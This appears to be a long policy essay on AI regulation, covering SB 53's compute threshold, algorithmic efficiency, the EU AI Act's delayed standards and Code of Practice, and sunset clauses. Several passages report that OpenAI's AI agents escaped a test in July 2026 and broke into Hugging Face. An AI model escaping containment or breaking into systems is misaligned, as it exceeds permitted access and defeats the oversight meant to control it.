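Anthropic reported the opposite problem on 4 December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms and said that public estimates of Anthropic's compute had usually been too high.

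The same day, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss capable models if used by itself, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic had called the figure a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers' models. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

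*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes McCandlish's clarification that the totals include reinforcement learning, so leaving out that computation does not explain why the models fall below the threshold. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" still allows for the largest Claude models to exceed 10²⁶ operations. If one of them does, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53 and has to publish a framework. But several of the law's duties apply model by model, and they do not cover a model that advances the frontier with 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

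California's SB 53 missed a serious incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. State officials said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. McCandlish blames the law's reliance on the 10²⁶ compute threshold. The definition of an incident may matter as much, since SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, and a lower compute threshold would not change that.

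The California Legislature foresaw part of the problem. *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The Legislature did not foresee that frontier models would fall below the computing-power threshold within a year.

### How fast a threshold ages

A fixed threshold goes out of date in two ways. Companies buy more chips, so more models cross the threshold each year. Developers also find better training methods, so a model of a given ability takes fewer operations to train and may no longer reach the threshold.

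If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, the time until a tenth of the original amount is enough is

ln 10 / ln *g* years

The answer depends heavily on *g*, the rate at which efficiency improves. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts AI models and tests on a single scale, so it can compare models that never took the same test. It estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. In 2020, OpenAI researchers estimated a much slower rate, with efficiency doubling every 16 months.

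| Improvement in efficiency | Compute needed after a year | Time until a tenth is enough | Compute needed in December 2026 to match a 10²⁶ model of October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold a year | 17% | 1.3 years | 4 × 10²³ |
| Double every 16 months | 59% | 4.4 years | 2 × 10²⁵ |

OpenAI's researchers studied image-recognition programs over the period 2012 to 2019. Ho and colleagues studied systems closer to those that AI laws now regulate, and their estimate fits Anthropic's experience better. At the sixfold rate, matching a 10²⁶-operation model from the month Newsom signed SB 53 would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations by December 2026. Anthropic's proposal to divide the threshold by ten roughly makes up for that. McCandlish thinks progress may speed up as AI does more of the research, in which case even 1.3 years is too long.

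At the sixfold rate, a regulator would have to lower the threshold about every four and a half months to keep it within a factor of two of the right value. It could write these reductions into the law in advance, much as governments index benefits to inflation, but a threshold that started at 10²⁵ would fall to 10²³ in about two and a half years. By the rental price used earlier, a training run of that size costs about $140,000, which a university laboratory could afford. A compute threshold can therefore follow a fixed level of capability for only a few years before it covers a large part of the industry.

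The number of models above any fixed threshold is also growing. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10²⁶. Epoch AI concludes from its own projections that regulators will have to either handle many more models or raise the threshold. Raising it would leave out more efficient models, while lowering it would bring in more models that are far from the frontier.

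### What counts, and who can check

Even the simplicity of the number is partly an illusion. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that a legislator would have to settle:

- Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote. Does the compute used to write that text count?
- If a training run crashes and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, do the repeated operations count twice?
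- If a model keeps learning after release, does the compute used to run it count as training?
- If a regulated model discovers a better design, and the developer uses that design to train a smaller model, should the law cover the smaller model as well?

The EU AI Act's preamble counts the computation used to generate training text. The definition in California's SB 53 does not mention it, so a developer could exceed 10²⁶ operations under the EU's method but not under California's.

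Operations also vary in size, because chips can work with 16-bit numbers or with less precise 8-bit ones. Nesov writes that older chips do about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, and that Nvidia's newer Rubin chips do 4.4 times as many. SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying their precision, so a developer who switches to 8-bit arithmetic might pass the threshold sooner with the same chips and much the same result.

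Compute is also harder for outsiders to check than legislators hoped, because AI companies usually keep it secret from competitors. Nesov had estimated in detail that the Opus 4 series of Claude models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, counted in 8-bit arithmetic. After Anthropic's disclosure, he halved his estimate of the chips Anthropic had needed. An inspector with a legal right to see a company's records would do better, but a journalist or a rival could not tell whether the company had wrongly left a model out.

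### Two ways to repair the number

The EU has several ways to deal with a poorly set threshold. Under the AI Act, the test for systemic risk is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Exceeding 10²⁵ operations only creates a presumption that it does. A developer above the line can argue to the European Commission that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, based on factors such as its test results and number of users. It can change the number itself through a delegated act, which the Parliament and the Council have three months to block, or six if either asks for more time.

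Delegated acts can be slow, and changing one number in the payment rules took 21 months. But the Commission can designate individual models in the meantime. The category can still be applied if the computing-power threshold fails, so the EU has attached a precise rule to something closer to a principle.

California's threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a model below it is outside the law however capable it is. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must report to the legislature on whether to update the definitions, but it can only recommend changes. An earlier bill, *SB 1047*, would have required a state agency to update that bill's definition by regulation each year, also starting by 1 January 2027. An early draft of SB 53 let the attorney general redefine which developers it covered, according to a California Assembly committee's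 analysis.

The department stopped taking public comments on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in and six months before Anthropic's disclosure. It must also prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that tell developers before training whether the law covers them. Compute meets these criteria better than most alternatives.

Legislators would then have to pass a bill. California bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to make them urgent or the state uses another special route (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A bill passed in 2027 would ordinarily start in January 2028. At the sixfold rate, by about March 2028 developers could use fewer than 10²⁵ operations to match a model that took just under 10²⁶ in December 2026. A new 10²⁵ threshold would therefore cover models of that ability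 for only about three months. If efficiency doubled every 16 months instead, the threshold would cover them until 2031.

The legislature may act sooner or go further. On 18 November 2026 the Governor of California announced recommendations from a separate review, including baseline standards for all AI companies and a power to order dangerous systems shut down (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Baseline standards for all companies would make the frontier threshold less important. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to start working with legislators on the recommendations in January.

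| Provision | Start | First clear evidence | Replacement | Working life | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ reporting trigger, US executive order | October 2023 | None before the order ended | None | At least 1 year 2 months | Not applicable |
| 10²⁵ presumption, EU | August 2025 | None yet | Not needed so far | At least 1 year 4 months | None |
| 10²⁶ definition, California | January 2026 | December 2026 | January 2028 on the usual timetable | 11 months | 1 year 1 month |

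Based on these dates, California's definition would be out of date for 54% of the two years after it took effect. That is an underestimate, because the Claude models that advanced the frontier came out during 2026, but Anthropic revealed their compute only at the end of the year. Ball and Ramakrishnan warned in July 2025, before Newsom signed the law, that a 10²⁶ threshold was probably missing capable models. Their example was o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many larger models at coding and mathematics.

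### The objection to 10²⁵

David Sacks, who advised the Trump administration on AI, objected to the lower threshold on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that smaller firms and independent developers would have to pay for safeguards meant for much more advanced systems, giving an advantage to large laboratories, which could absorb the expense more easily. He puts leading models near 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

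Sacks's figure and Kaplan's can both be right, because a company's largest model may approach 10²⁷ while most of its releases stay below 10²⁶. Important models from a single company could then differ in compute by a factor of ten or more, and a threshold based on the largest would miss the others. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ and that Anthropic's next very large model may take around 1.5 × 10²⁷.

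The cost to small developers is a reasonable worry. Kumar and Manning forecast that a 10²⁵ threshold would cover about twice as many models as a 10²⁶ threshold. But a law can limit the cost through its choice of which duties the threshold triggers and by adding a test of company size. IT之家 describes Anthropic's proposal as a threshold for large developers, and SB 53 already reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A start-up that spends $14 million on a training run would not meet that revenue test. Sacks's objection is much stronger against a law that uses 10²⁵ as its only test.

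### Triggers based on companies or spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. A law might cover any developer that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or on compute. By their count, only five to ten American firms were producing frontier systems in 2025. American law has long regulated banks and insurers at the company level, because their products change quickly while the firms remain. The FCA's principles also apply to firms, whatever they sell.

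Better training methods usually do not take a leading developer below a threshold based on company spending, because the developer spends the savings on more research. Covering the whole company also lets the law address risks that are not tied to any one model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or leaking a valuable training method. A company also knows its budget before it begins to train anything.

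A company threshold would miss small developers who copy a large one's methods cheaply, a danger that SB 53's drafters left to future legislation. It would also require a firm that makes phones, runs data centres and trains models to decide which of its engineers are doing AI research, and the firm might prefer to count few of them. Auditors have long experience with accounting questions like that, but very little with counting the operations in a restarted training run.

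Basing the threshold on the cost of a training run, as SB 1047 did with its $100 million test, is less promising. Chips provide more compute per dollar each year, so a fixed dollar threshold corresponds to more and more compute. This keeps small developers exempt, but like a compute threshold, it misses models that get their abilities from better algorithms, because they are still cheap to train.

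The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, combined several of these ideas. It listed six measures of scale, including a company's valuation, its research spending and a compute threshold that a new commission could adjust. To be covered, a company would also need to have AI systems above a capability level set by the commission (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). Using several measures makes the law harder to avoid than using one, but it also makes it harder for a developer to work out whether the law applies.

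### Testing for capability directly

McCandlish wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much they speed up AI research. That would deal with the efficiency problem, since a model that can break into a company's network is equally dangerous whether it took 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations to train. But capability tests come after at least part of training, when the developer may already be using the model internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that researchers still disagree about which capabilities and tendencies are dangerous, and that the law is needed partly to find out which ones are.

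Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November review of public models, that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure. A threshold written as a score on a particular test could therefore go out of date as quickly as one written as a number of computing operations.

Kaplan considers another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the initial stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use it to set shared limits on their progress. Pretraining loss reflects gains from better algorithms as well as extra compute, and developers already use it to forecast how strong a model will be. But it does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, which accounted for much of o1-mini's ability.

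The measures fail in different circumstances, so they work better together. A spending threshold could identify the few companies that need continuous supervision, and the regulator could require a short notice from other developers above a low compute threshold. Capability tests would help the regulator decide which models need stricter safeguards. The regulator would still need the power to designate a model that all of these had missed. The European Commission has this power, but California's Department of Technology does not.

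## The EU AI Act and its late technical standards

The Commission's power to designate a model comes from a chapter that legislators added late to the AI Act. The Act's longest list of duties concerns "high-risk" AI systems, and the details of those duties depend on technical standards that private organisations write. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives examples of high-risk systems: software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and the AI in a surgical robot.

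The EU has regulated products such as toys, lifts and machinery in this way since the 1980s. Legislators write down what a product must achieve, and standards bodies work out how. For high-risk AI the process has six steps:

1. The Act defines which systems are high-risk. Annex III lists uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Annex I lists EU product laws, and AI that keeps people safe in the products they cover, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk.
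2. Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements. A company must manage risks, use suitable data, document the system, make it keep logs, give its users clear information, allow for human oversight, and make the system accurate, robust and secure.
3. The Commission asks two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to turn these requirements into detailed standards. Their joint committee on AI, known as JTC 21, drafts them.
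4. The public comments on each draft in an "enquiry", the committee revises it, and national standards bodies normally vote on the result.
5. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, and it becomes a harmonised standard.
6. A company that follows a harmonised standard gains a "presumption of conformity". Authorities must assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers, unless they have evidence that it doesn't.

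Companies may ignore the standards, but then they must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. For most Annex III uses, the company assesses its own system, so without a standard it has to decide alone whether the system is accurate enough. Makers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, must bring in an outside testing body unless they follow harmonised standards.

### Accuracy, from article to draft

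Article 15 requires a high-risk system to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout its life. Robustness means coping with errors, faults and unexpected inputs. In the instructions for use, the company must state how accurate the system is and by what measure. The article sets no minimum score and prescribes no test.

A company needs more detail than that. Suppose a bank uses AI to screen 10,000 loan applicants, 100 of whom would fail to repay. A program that approves everybody would be right 99% of the time but useless for screening. It would be better to measure how many bad loans the program catches and how many reliable applicants it turns away. A standard could specify which of these measures the bank should report and what data it should test on.

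The European Commission's *Draft Standardisation Request* listed accuracy and robustness in December 2022, when the Act was still a proposal. The formal request of May 2023 made them two separate items, according to *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for experts from StandICT.eu, a project that supports people who work on standards. JTC 21 first combined them with logging, transparency and human oversight in one "trustworthiness framework". It circulated a working draft on 12 November 2024, according to StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024).

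In May 2025 accuracy and robustness became a separate draft, Part 2 of the framework, according to the German standards institute's project register (DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*). Comments on the draft closed on 6 January 2026 (*prSRPS EN 18229-2* (2025), from the Serbian standards body ISS), and the committee planned to open the public enquiry that February. But Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July 2026 list from Luxembourg of the main European AI standards, includes no part on accuracy or robustness. By then Part 2 covered transparency instead. On 4 August the committee restarted the accuracy work as a separate project, Part 4 (DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry for that part).

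More than three years after the request, the accuracy standard was formally a new project. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as containing concepts, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. Such a broad standard can set out how a bank should choose and report its accuracy measures, but it can hardly set a single acceptable error rate for loans, exams and job applications. Companies will probably still have to judge what level of accuracy is "appropriate".

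### The timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act. |
| May 2023 | It requests standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force. |
| April 2025 | The standards bodies miss the deadline. |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates its request and extends the deadline to August. |
| August 2025 | The standards bodies miss the second deadline. |
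| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk duties. |
| 8 July 2026 | Parliament and the Council sign the amending Regulation 2026/1744. |
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment enters into force, six days before most high-risk duties were due to start. |
| 14 October 2026 | The Official Journal cites the first harmonised standard. |
| 2 December 2027 | The duties start for Annex III uses. |
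| 2 August 2028 | The duties start for AI in Annex I products. |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment's text in the Official Journal, records Parliament's vote on 16 June 2026, the Council's decision on 29 June and the signing on 8 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, wrongly gives the date of adoption as 29 May. The amendment delayed the start for Annex III uses by sixteen months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, though some commentators say seventeen. The delay for AI in Annex I products was twelve months.

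The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to design, test and monitor its AI. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and its citation to 14 October, almost three and a half years after the request. Of all the standards, this one probably depends least on how AI works, since a company can keep good records and assign responsibilities whatever kind of model it sells. As of October 2026, the standards bodies were still developing the other standards.

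The public enquiry on EN 18286 closed on 22 January 2026, so the remaining steps took almost nine months. If the accuracy standard takes as long, its enquiry must close by mid-March 2027 for the Official Journal to cite it by 2 December 2027, the day companies' duties start.

### Why the standards were late

The Commission asked for the standards a year before legislators finished the Act, so the committee spent that year drafting for a law whose text was still changing. The Commission updated the request to match the final Act only in June 2025, two months after the original deadline for the standards.

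In April 2025, the month of the first deadline, the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) warned readers to expect delays. That November, Commission officials told the committee that a shortage of technical expertise had largely caused the delays, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Around 200 people from 22 European countries had registered for the meeting, so the committee had plenty of members, but presumably too few who both understood subjects such as robustness testing and had time to write standards.

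The committee also took on extra work in 2024 by declining to develop two of the key standards jointly with the international bodies ISO and IEC, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). It had some reason to decline, because the existing international standard on AI management does not cover everything the Act requires, but drafting separately meant that European experts had to settle more questions themselves. Members filed more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the risk management draft. The Commission reviewed the cybersecurity draft and concluded it would not qualify as a harmonised standard, so its drafters had to rewrite much of it.

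The draft standard on cybersecurity reached public enquiry in May 2026, more than eight months late, and is planned for publication in January 2027 (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18282*). The draft on logging reached public enquiry the same month, fifteen months late (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18229-1*).

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to finish the standards by the end of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts already active in the committee would complete six of the most delayed drafts. The two bodies also allowed drafts to skip the final vote. Work sped up, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February, but fewer people had a say in the result.

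The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, questioned the transparency of the standard-setting process after the Commission said it could not make the minutes of the committee's meetings public. The Ombudsman also asked whether the Commission would write its own "common specifications" if the standards proved deficient. The Act allows this when standards are late or inadequate, and a company that follows the specifications gets the same presumption of conformity. The Commission had this option after the first missed deadline, but it had no common specifications ready when legislators postponed the duties.

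The delays came mostly from an early start, too few specialists and a slow way of reaching agreement. A committee writing standards for a technology that had stopped changing could have had the same problems. The novelty of AI did contribute, because few people know how to test a neural network's robustness and they have better-paid work. But neither the Commission nor the legislators blamed the delays on new models making the drafts obsolete.

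### What the amendment changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the high-risk duties should start once standards and other support were available, and no later than the dates that are now law. Parliament and the Council kept only the dates. Tying the start to the standards would have given the people writing them, many of whom work for companies the Act covers, some control over when the duties began. A fixed date avoids this, but it may arrive before the standards are ready, as the previous date did.

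Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and said the postponement was meant to prevent legal uncertainty (European Parliament press release, *AI Act*, 2026). According to the preamble of the amending regulation, another reason for the postponement was that national governments had been slow to appoint authorities to enforce the Act and to set up the system for outside testing.

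The delay exempts more systems, because the high-risk duties do not apply to a system already on the market when they start, unless its maker later changes its design significantly. (Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) A company that launches a CV-sorting program in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. American medical device rules gave companies a similar reason to "lock" their models, and under the AI Act too, companies that keep improving their software would face the duties first.

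In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". She thinks the Act's real problems are overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems, which a later start date does not solve. She is right that most of the demands survived, but besides moving dates, the amendment softened the duty to train staff in AI, moved machinery to its own sectoral law, and let the Commission switch off requirements that another product law already covers. Her complaint also differs from the futility argument, since a duty can be excessive without being out of date.

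One change did respond to technology. The Act's original list of banned practices did not specifically cover AI that makes child sexual abuse material or fake nude images of real people without their consent. The Commission's proposal did not either, but Parliament and the Council added a ban, citing the widespread use of such systems. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers systems built to make such material, as well as general image generators that foreseeably produce it and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Because legislators used this general standard, they did not have to list the safeguards that work in 2026.

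### Did the AI Act prove the futility argument?

There is a fairly strong case that the EU AI Act has failed to keep pace with AI. The Commission's 2021 proposal left out general-purpose AI, which became the most important kind within two years. Legislators left the technical detail to standards bodies so that it could stay current, but most of that detail still does not exist. They then made 43 numbered amendments to the Act when it was less than two years old. The first duties for high-risk systems will start more than six and a half years after the proposal.

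The other reading is that the broad duties still worked and only the detail was missing. Article 15 and the articles on risk management, logging, transparency and human oversight have the same wording as in 2024. The amendment changed two of the seven articles that contain the requirements, mainly to let more companies use sensitive data to check for bias and to simplify small companies' paperwork. Nobody in the legislature successfully argued that advances in AI had made accuracy or human oversight the wrong thing to require.

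This second reading is closer to what happened, but it gives the duties too much credit. They have not yet applied to anyone, so nobody knows whether a court can work with "an appropriate level of accuracy" or whether companies will comply only on paper. One can say only that three years of rapid AI progress, from the first request for standards to the amendment, gave legislators no reason to rewrite the duties.

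The history is less encouraging for delegation. According to the futility argument, statutes are the slow part of regulation, and the usual remedy is to move the detail somewhere quicker, but the AI Act was ready before its standards. Who receives the task seems to matter a great deal. The payment standards came from the European Banking Authority, an agency with its own staff, and took legal effect less than two and a half years after the directive. JTC 21 depends largely on experts who have other jobs, and it needs their agreement.

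The EU could also have let the duties start in August 2026 without standards. Data protection law took effect this way in 2018: companies had to follow its principles immediately, and regulators explained the details later. This would have been feasible, though uncomfortable, for Annex III uses, where most companies assess themselves. It would have been harder for products that need outside certification, because too few testing bodies had approval to examine AI. The postponement was therefore partly a choice to spare companies uncertainty by delaying protections for the people whom high-risk systems evaluate.

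### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The Act's chapter on general-purpose models requires all their developers to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also test their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply.

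As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked for any standards on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's briefing. The Commission relies instead on a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted after consulting companies, academics and campaign groups. They started in September 2024 and published the final version on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline. Most leading Western developers signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

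That chapter rarely tells developers which test to run. A signatory writes a framework that sets out how it will identify and limit systemic risks, including loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Before releasing a model, it runs evaluations that are at least "state of the art", compares the results with the limits it has set, and adds safeguards if necessary. It then reports to the AI Office, which supervises these models within the Commission, and reassesses the framework at least once a year. The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, beyond what the industry accepts as best practice, so a company cannot defend a weak test just by showing that its competitors use it.

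If the Code had named the tasks that METR was using in 2025 to measure AI agents, it would have required a test that METR replaced within seven months. Instead, it requires developers to adopt better tests as researchers produce them, so it does not need to be amended when testing methods improve.

As is usual with principles, the disadvantage is that a developer can't look up the state of the art, and the people best placed to say what it is mostly work for the companies under supervision. The AI Office needs enough experts of its own to be able to disagree with them. It also can't offer companies as much certainty in return, because signing the Code gives no presumption of conformity, according to the preamble of the EU's amending regulation. The amendment also removed the Commission's power to make a code generally valid across the EU.

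The Code does use exact numbers where AI progress hardly affects them. For example, signatories must send the AI Office a first report within five days if they learn that their model was probably involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. That wording looks broad enough to include the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which California's law did not cover. It is less clear that the Act applies to models a company uses only internally.

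### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The amendment also gave the AI Office sole authority over most AI products that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. The Office can inspect offices, order access to the system, accept binding promises, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily revenue.

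Four months is too short to judge how well these powers work. Even the Italian case against ChatGPT, which began quickly, took 19 months to reach a fine. The more useful test will be whether the AI Office tells a developer that its evaluations fall short of the state of the art, and whether the courts uphold that finding. British financial supervisors had principles broad enough to challenge Northern Rock but did not use them. The amendment provides that the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but the same sentence leaves the amount to the ordinary budget process.

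### The review clause

Article 112 of the Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. By August 2028, and every four years after that, it must report on whether the high-risk list needs whole new areas. By August 2029, and every four years after that, it must evaluate the entire Act.

The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list by itself through a delegated act, but only within the eight existing areas, which include employment, education and policing. It could add a new kind of hiring software this way. AI companions for lonely teenagers fit none of the eight areas, so Parliament and the Council would have to legislate to add them.

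The amendment postponed the duties but not the review dates. The first full evaluation was originally due three years after the Annex III duties started. It will now come twenty months after they start, and one year after the duties for AI in products start. The Commission will therefore have little evidence about the part of the Act that caused the most trouble, and the next full evaluation is not due until 2033.

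In the table, the start date counts as having failed when the Commission proposed to change it. The list of bans counts as having failed by the time Parliament voted to add to it, although legislators had noticed the gap earlier.

| Provision | Start | First clear evidence | Replacement | Working life | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk requirements, Articles 9 to 15 | December 2027 | None yet | Not needed so far | Not started | None |
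| August 2026 start date for most high-risk duties | Set in August 2024 | November 2025 | July 2026 | 1 year 3 months | 8 months |
| Original list of banned practices | February 2025 | By June 2026 | December 2026 | At most 1 year 4 months | At least 5 months |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | None yet | Not needed so far | At least 1 year 4 months | None |

The start date failed because standards and authorities were not in place, not because of new technology, so it is not stale in the strict sense. Both fixes were fast for EU legislation, and a deadline helped. Without an amendment by 2 August 2026, the high-risk duties would have started with no harmonised standards, which neither the companies nor most governments wanted. The cookie rules, which had no such deadline, have been waiting for a fix since 2017.

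## Laws written to expire

A sunset clause sets a date when a law expires, creating the kind of deadline that hurried the AI Act's amendment. To keep the law, its supporters have to win a second vote before that date, ideally with evidence of what the law has achieved. An ordinary statute stays in force until its opponents win a vote to repeal it.

Legislators have mostly used sunset clauses for extraordinary or controversial measures. During the pandemic they added such clauses to COVID-19 laws so that restrictions would not outlast the emergency (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022). Many American states also attach them to regulatory boards, usually at intervals of four to twelve years, according to the Mercatus Center (2015), a research centre at George Mason University. Before a board's expiry date, legislative staff or state auditors typically review it and recommend ending it, changing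 it or leaving it alone.

Those intervals are long for a technology that changes as fast as AI. A one-year sunset suits AI better, but it leaves lawmakers with very little experience to examine when the law expires.

### The case for an expiry date

Gersen (2007) argues in *Temporary Legislation*, a law review article, that an expiry date gives later lawmakers a fixed occasion to reconsider a statute with more and better information than was available when it passed. It also spreads the work of deciding over time and strengthens the legislature against the executive, presumably because officials who need a law renewed have to answer legislators' questions.

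Gersen's case study is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed to share their losses for three years. Insurers knew far better than Congress whether they could cover terrorism without help, and they had to explain why they still needed it each time they wanted it to continue. Congress renewed the programme four times by 2019, and over those renewals it cut the government's share of losses and raised the size of attack that triggers payment.

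A law that may expire is hard for firms to plan around. But Ranchordás (2015) argues in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary for laws to keep up with society, which gives people more certainty in the long run. The alternative is often a permanent law that no longer fits, which is also hard to plan around.

Ranchordás also studies experimental laws, which apply a rule for a limited time, or to a limited group, in order to test it. Ranchordás (2021), in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*, criticises many such schemes for designs so poor that nobody can tell what effect the rule had. If a state makes clinics disclose their chatbots for a year and complaints fall, it can't tell whether the rule was responsible without comparing them with similar clinics that did not have to disclose. In some cases Ranchordás would rather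 regulators wait than pass even a temporary rule, for instance until driverless cars are widely on sale.

### Renewal by habit

Kysar (2011) disputes that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Lawmakers vote on renewal under a deadline and with a crowded calendar, and lobbyists know the date in advance. The American tax credit for research began in 1981 as a temporary measure. Congress extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015, and companies had to lobby for it each time.

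Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises a 2025 study of American states by Quandt and Jones. The study's findings fall between these positions. Sunset clauses on agencies were associated with the most consistent gains, though the gains varied a good deal from state to state. Clauses on individual rules helped only if legislators actually examined the rule and the rule lapsed unless they acted. Otherwise the dates became "symbolic deadlines".

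The earlier invented example shows how much depends on this. A permanent rule was worth 1, and a one-year rule was worth 5 − *c*/2, where *c* is the harm done by a year of needless regulation. That assumed lawmakers would always renew a needed rule and drop an unneeded one. Suppose instead that they let a needed rule lapse with probability *p* (and count it then as worth nothing), and renew an unneeded one with probability *r*. The one-year rule is then worth

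5(1 − *p*) − 4*r* − (1 − *r*)*c*/2

If *c* is 1 and lawmakers never make a mistake, this comes to 4.5. If they let a fifth of needed rules lapse and renew half of the unneeded ones, it is 1.75. If they renew everything, it is 1, the same as the permanent rule's value.

### Utah's one-year law

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect on 1 May 2024 and was due to expire a year later. Its main provision, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*, required people in licensed occupations, such as accountants, psychologists and nurses, to tell customers when they were dealing with generative AI rather than a human. The Act also set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to consult businesses about regulation and run a "learning laboratory", in which companies developing AI could get temporary relief from state rules, according to Davis Polk's *Utah scales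 back reach of generative AI consumer protection law* (2025).

The 2025 legislature passed two relevant bills. The first, SB 332, only extended the Act's repeal date to 1 July 2027. The summary of provisions in the official text, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025), lists no other change and mentions no evaluation of the first year. LegiPlex's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025), a bill tracker's record, shows that legislators received the bill on 24 February and had a final version eleven days later. It gives the bill's purpose as allowing fuller discussion of AI's risks and benefits. The bill became law on 25 March, according to AGORA's *Utah S.B. 332 (Artificial Intelligence Revisions)* (2025), about five weeks before the Act would have ended.

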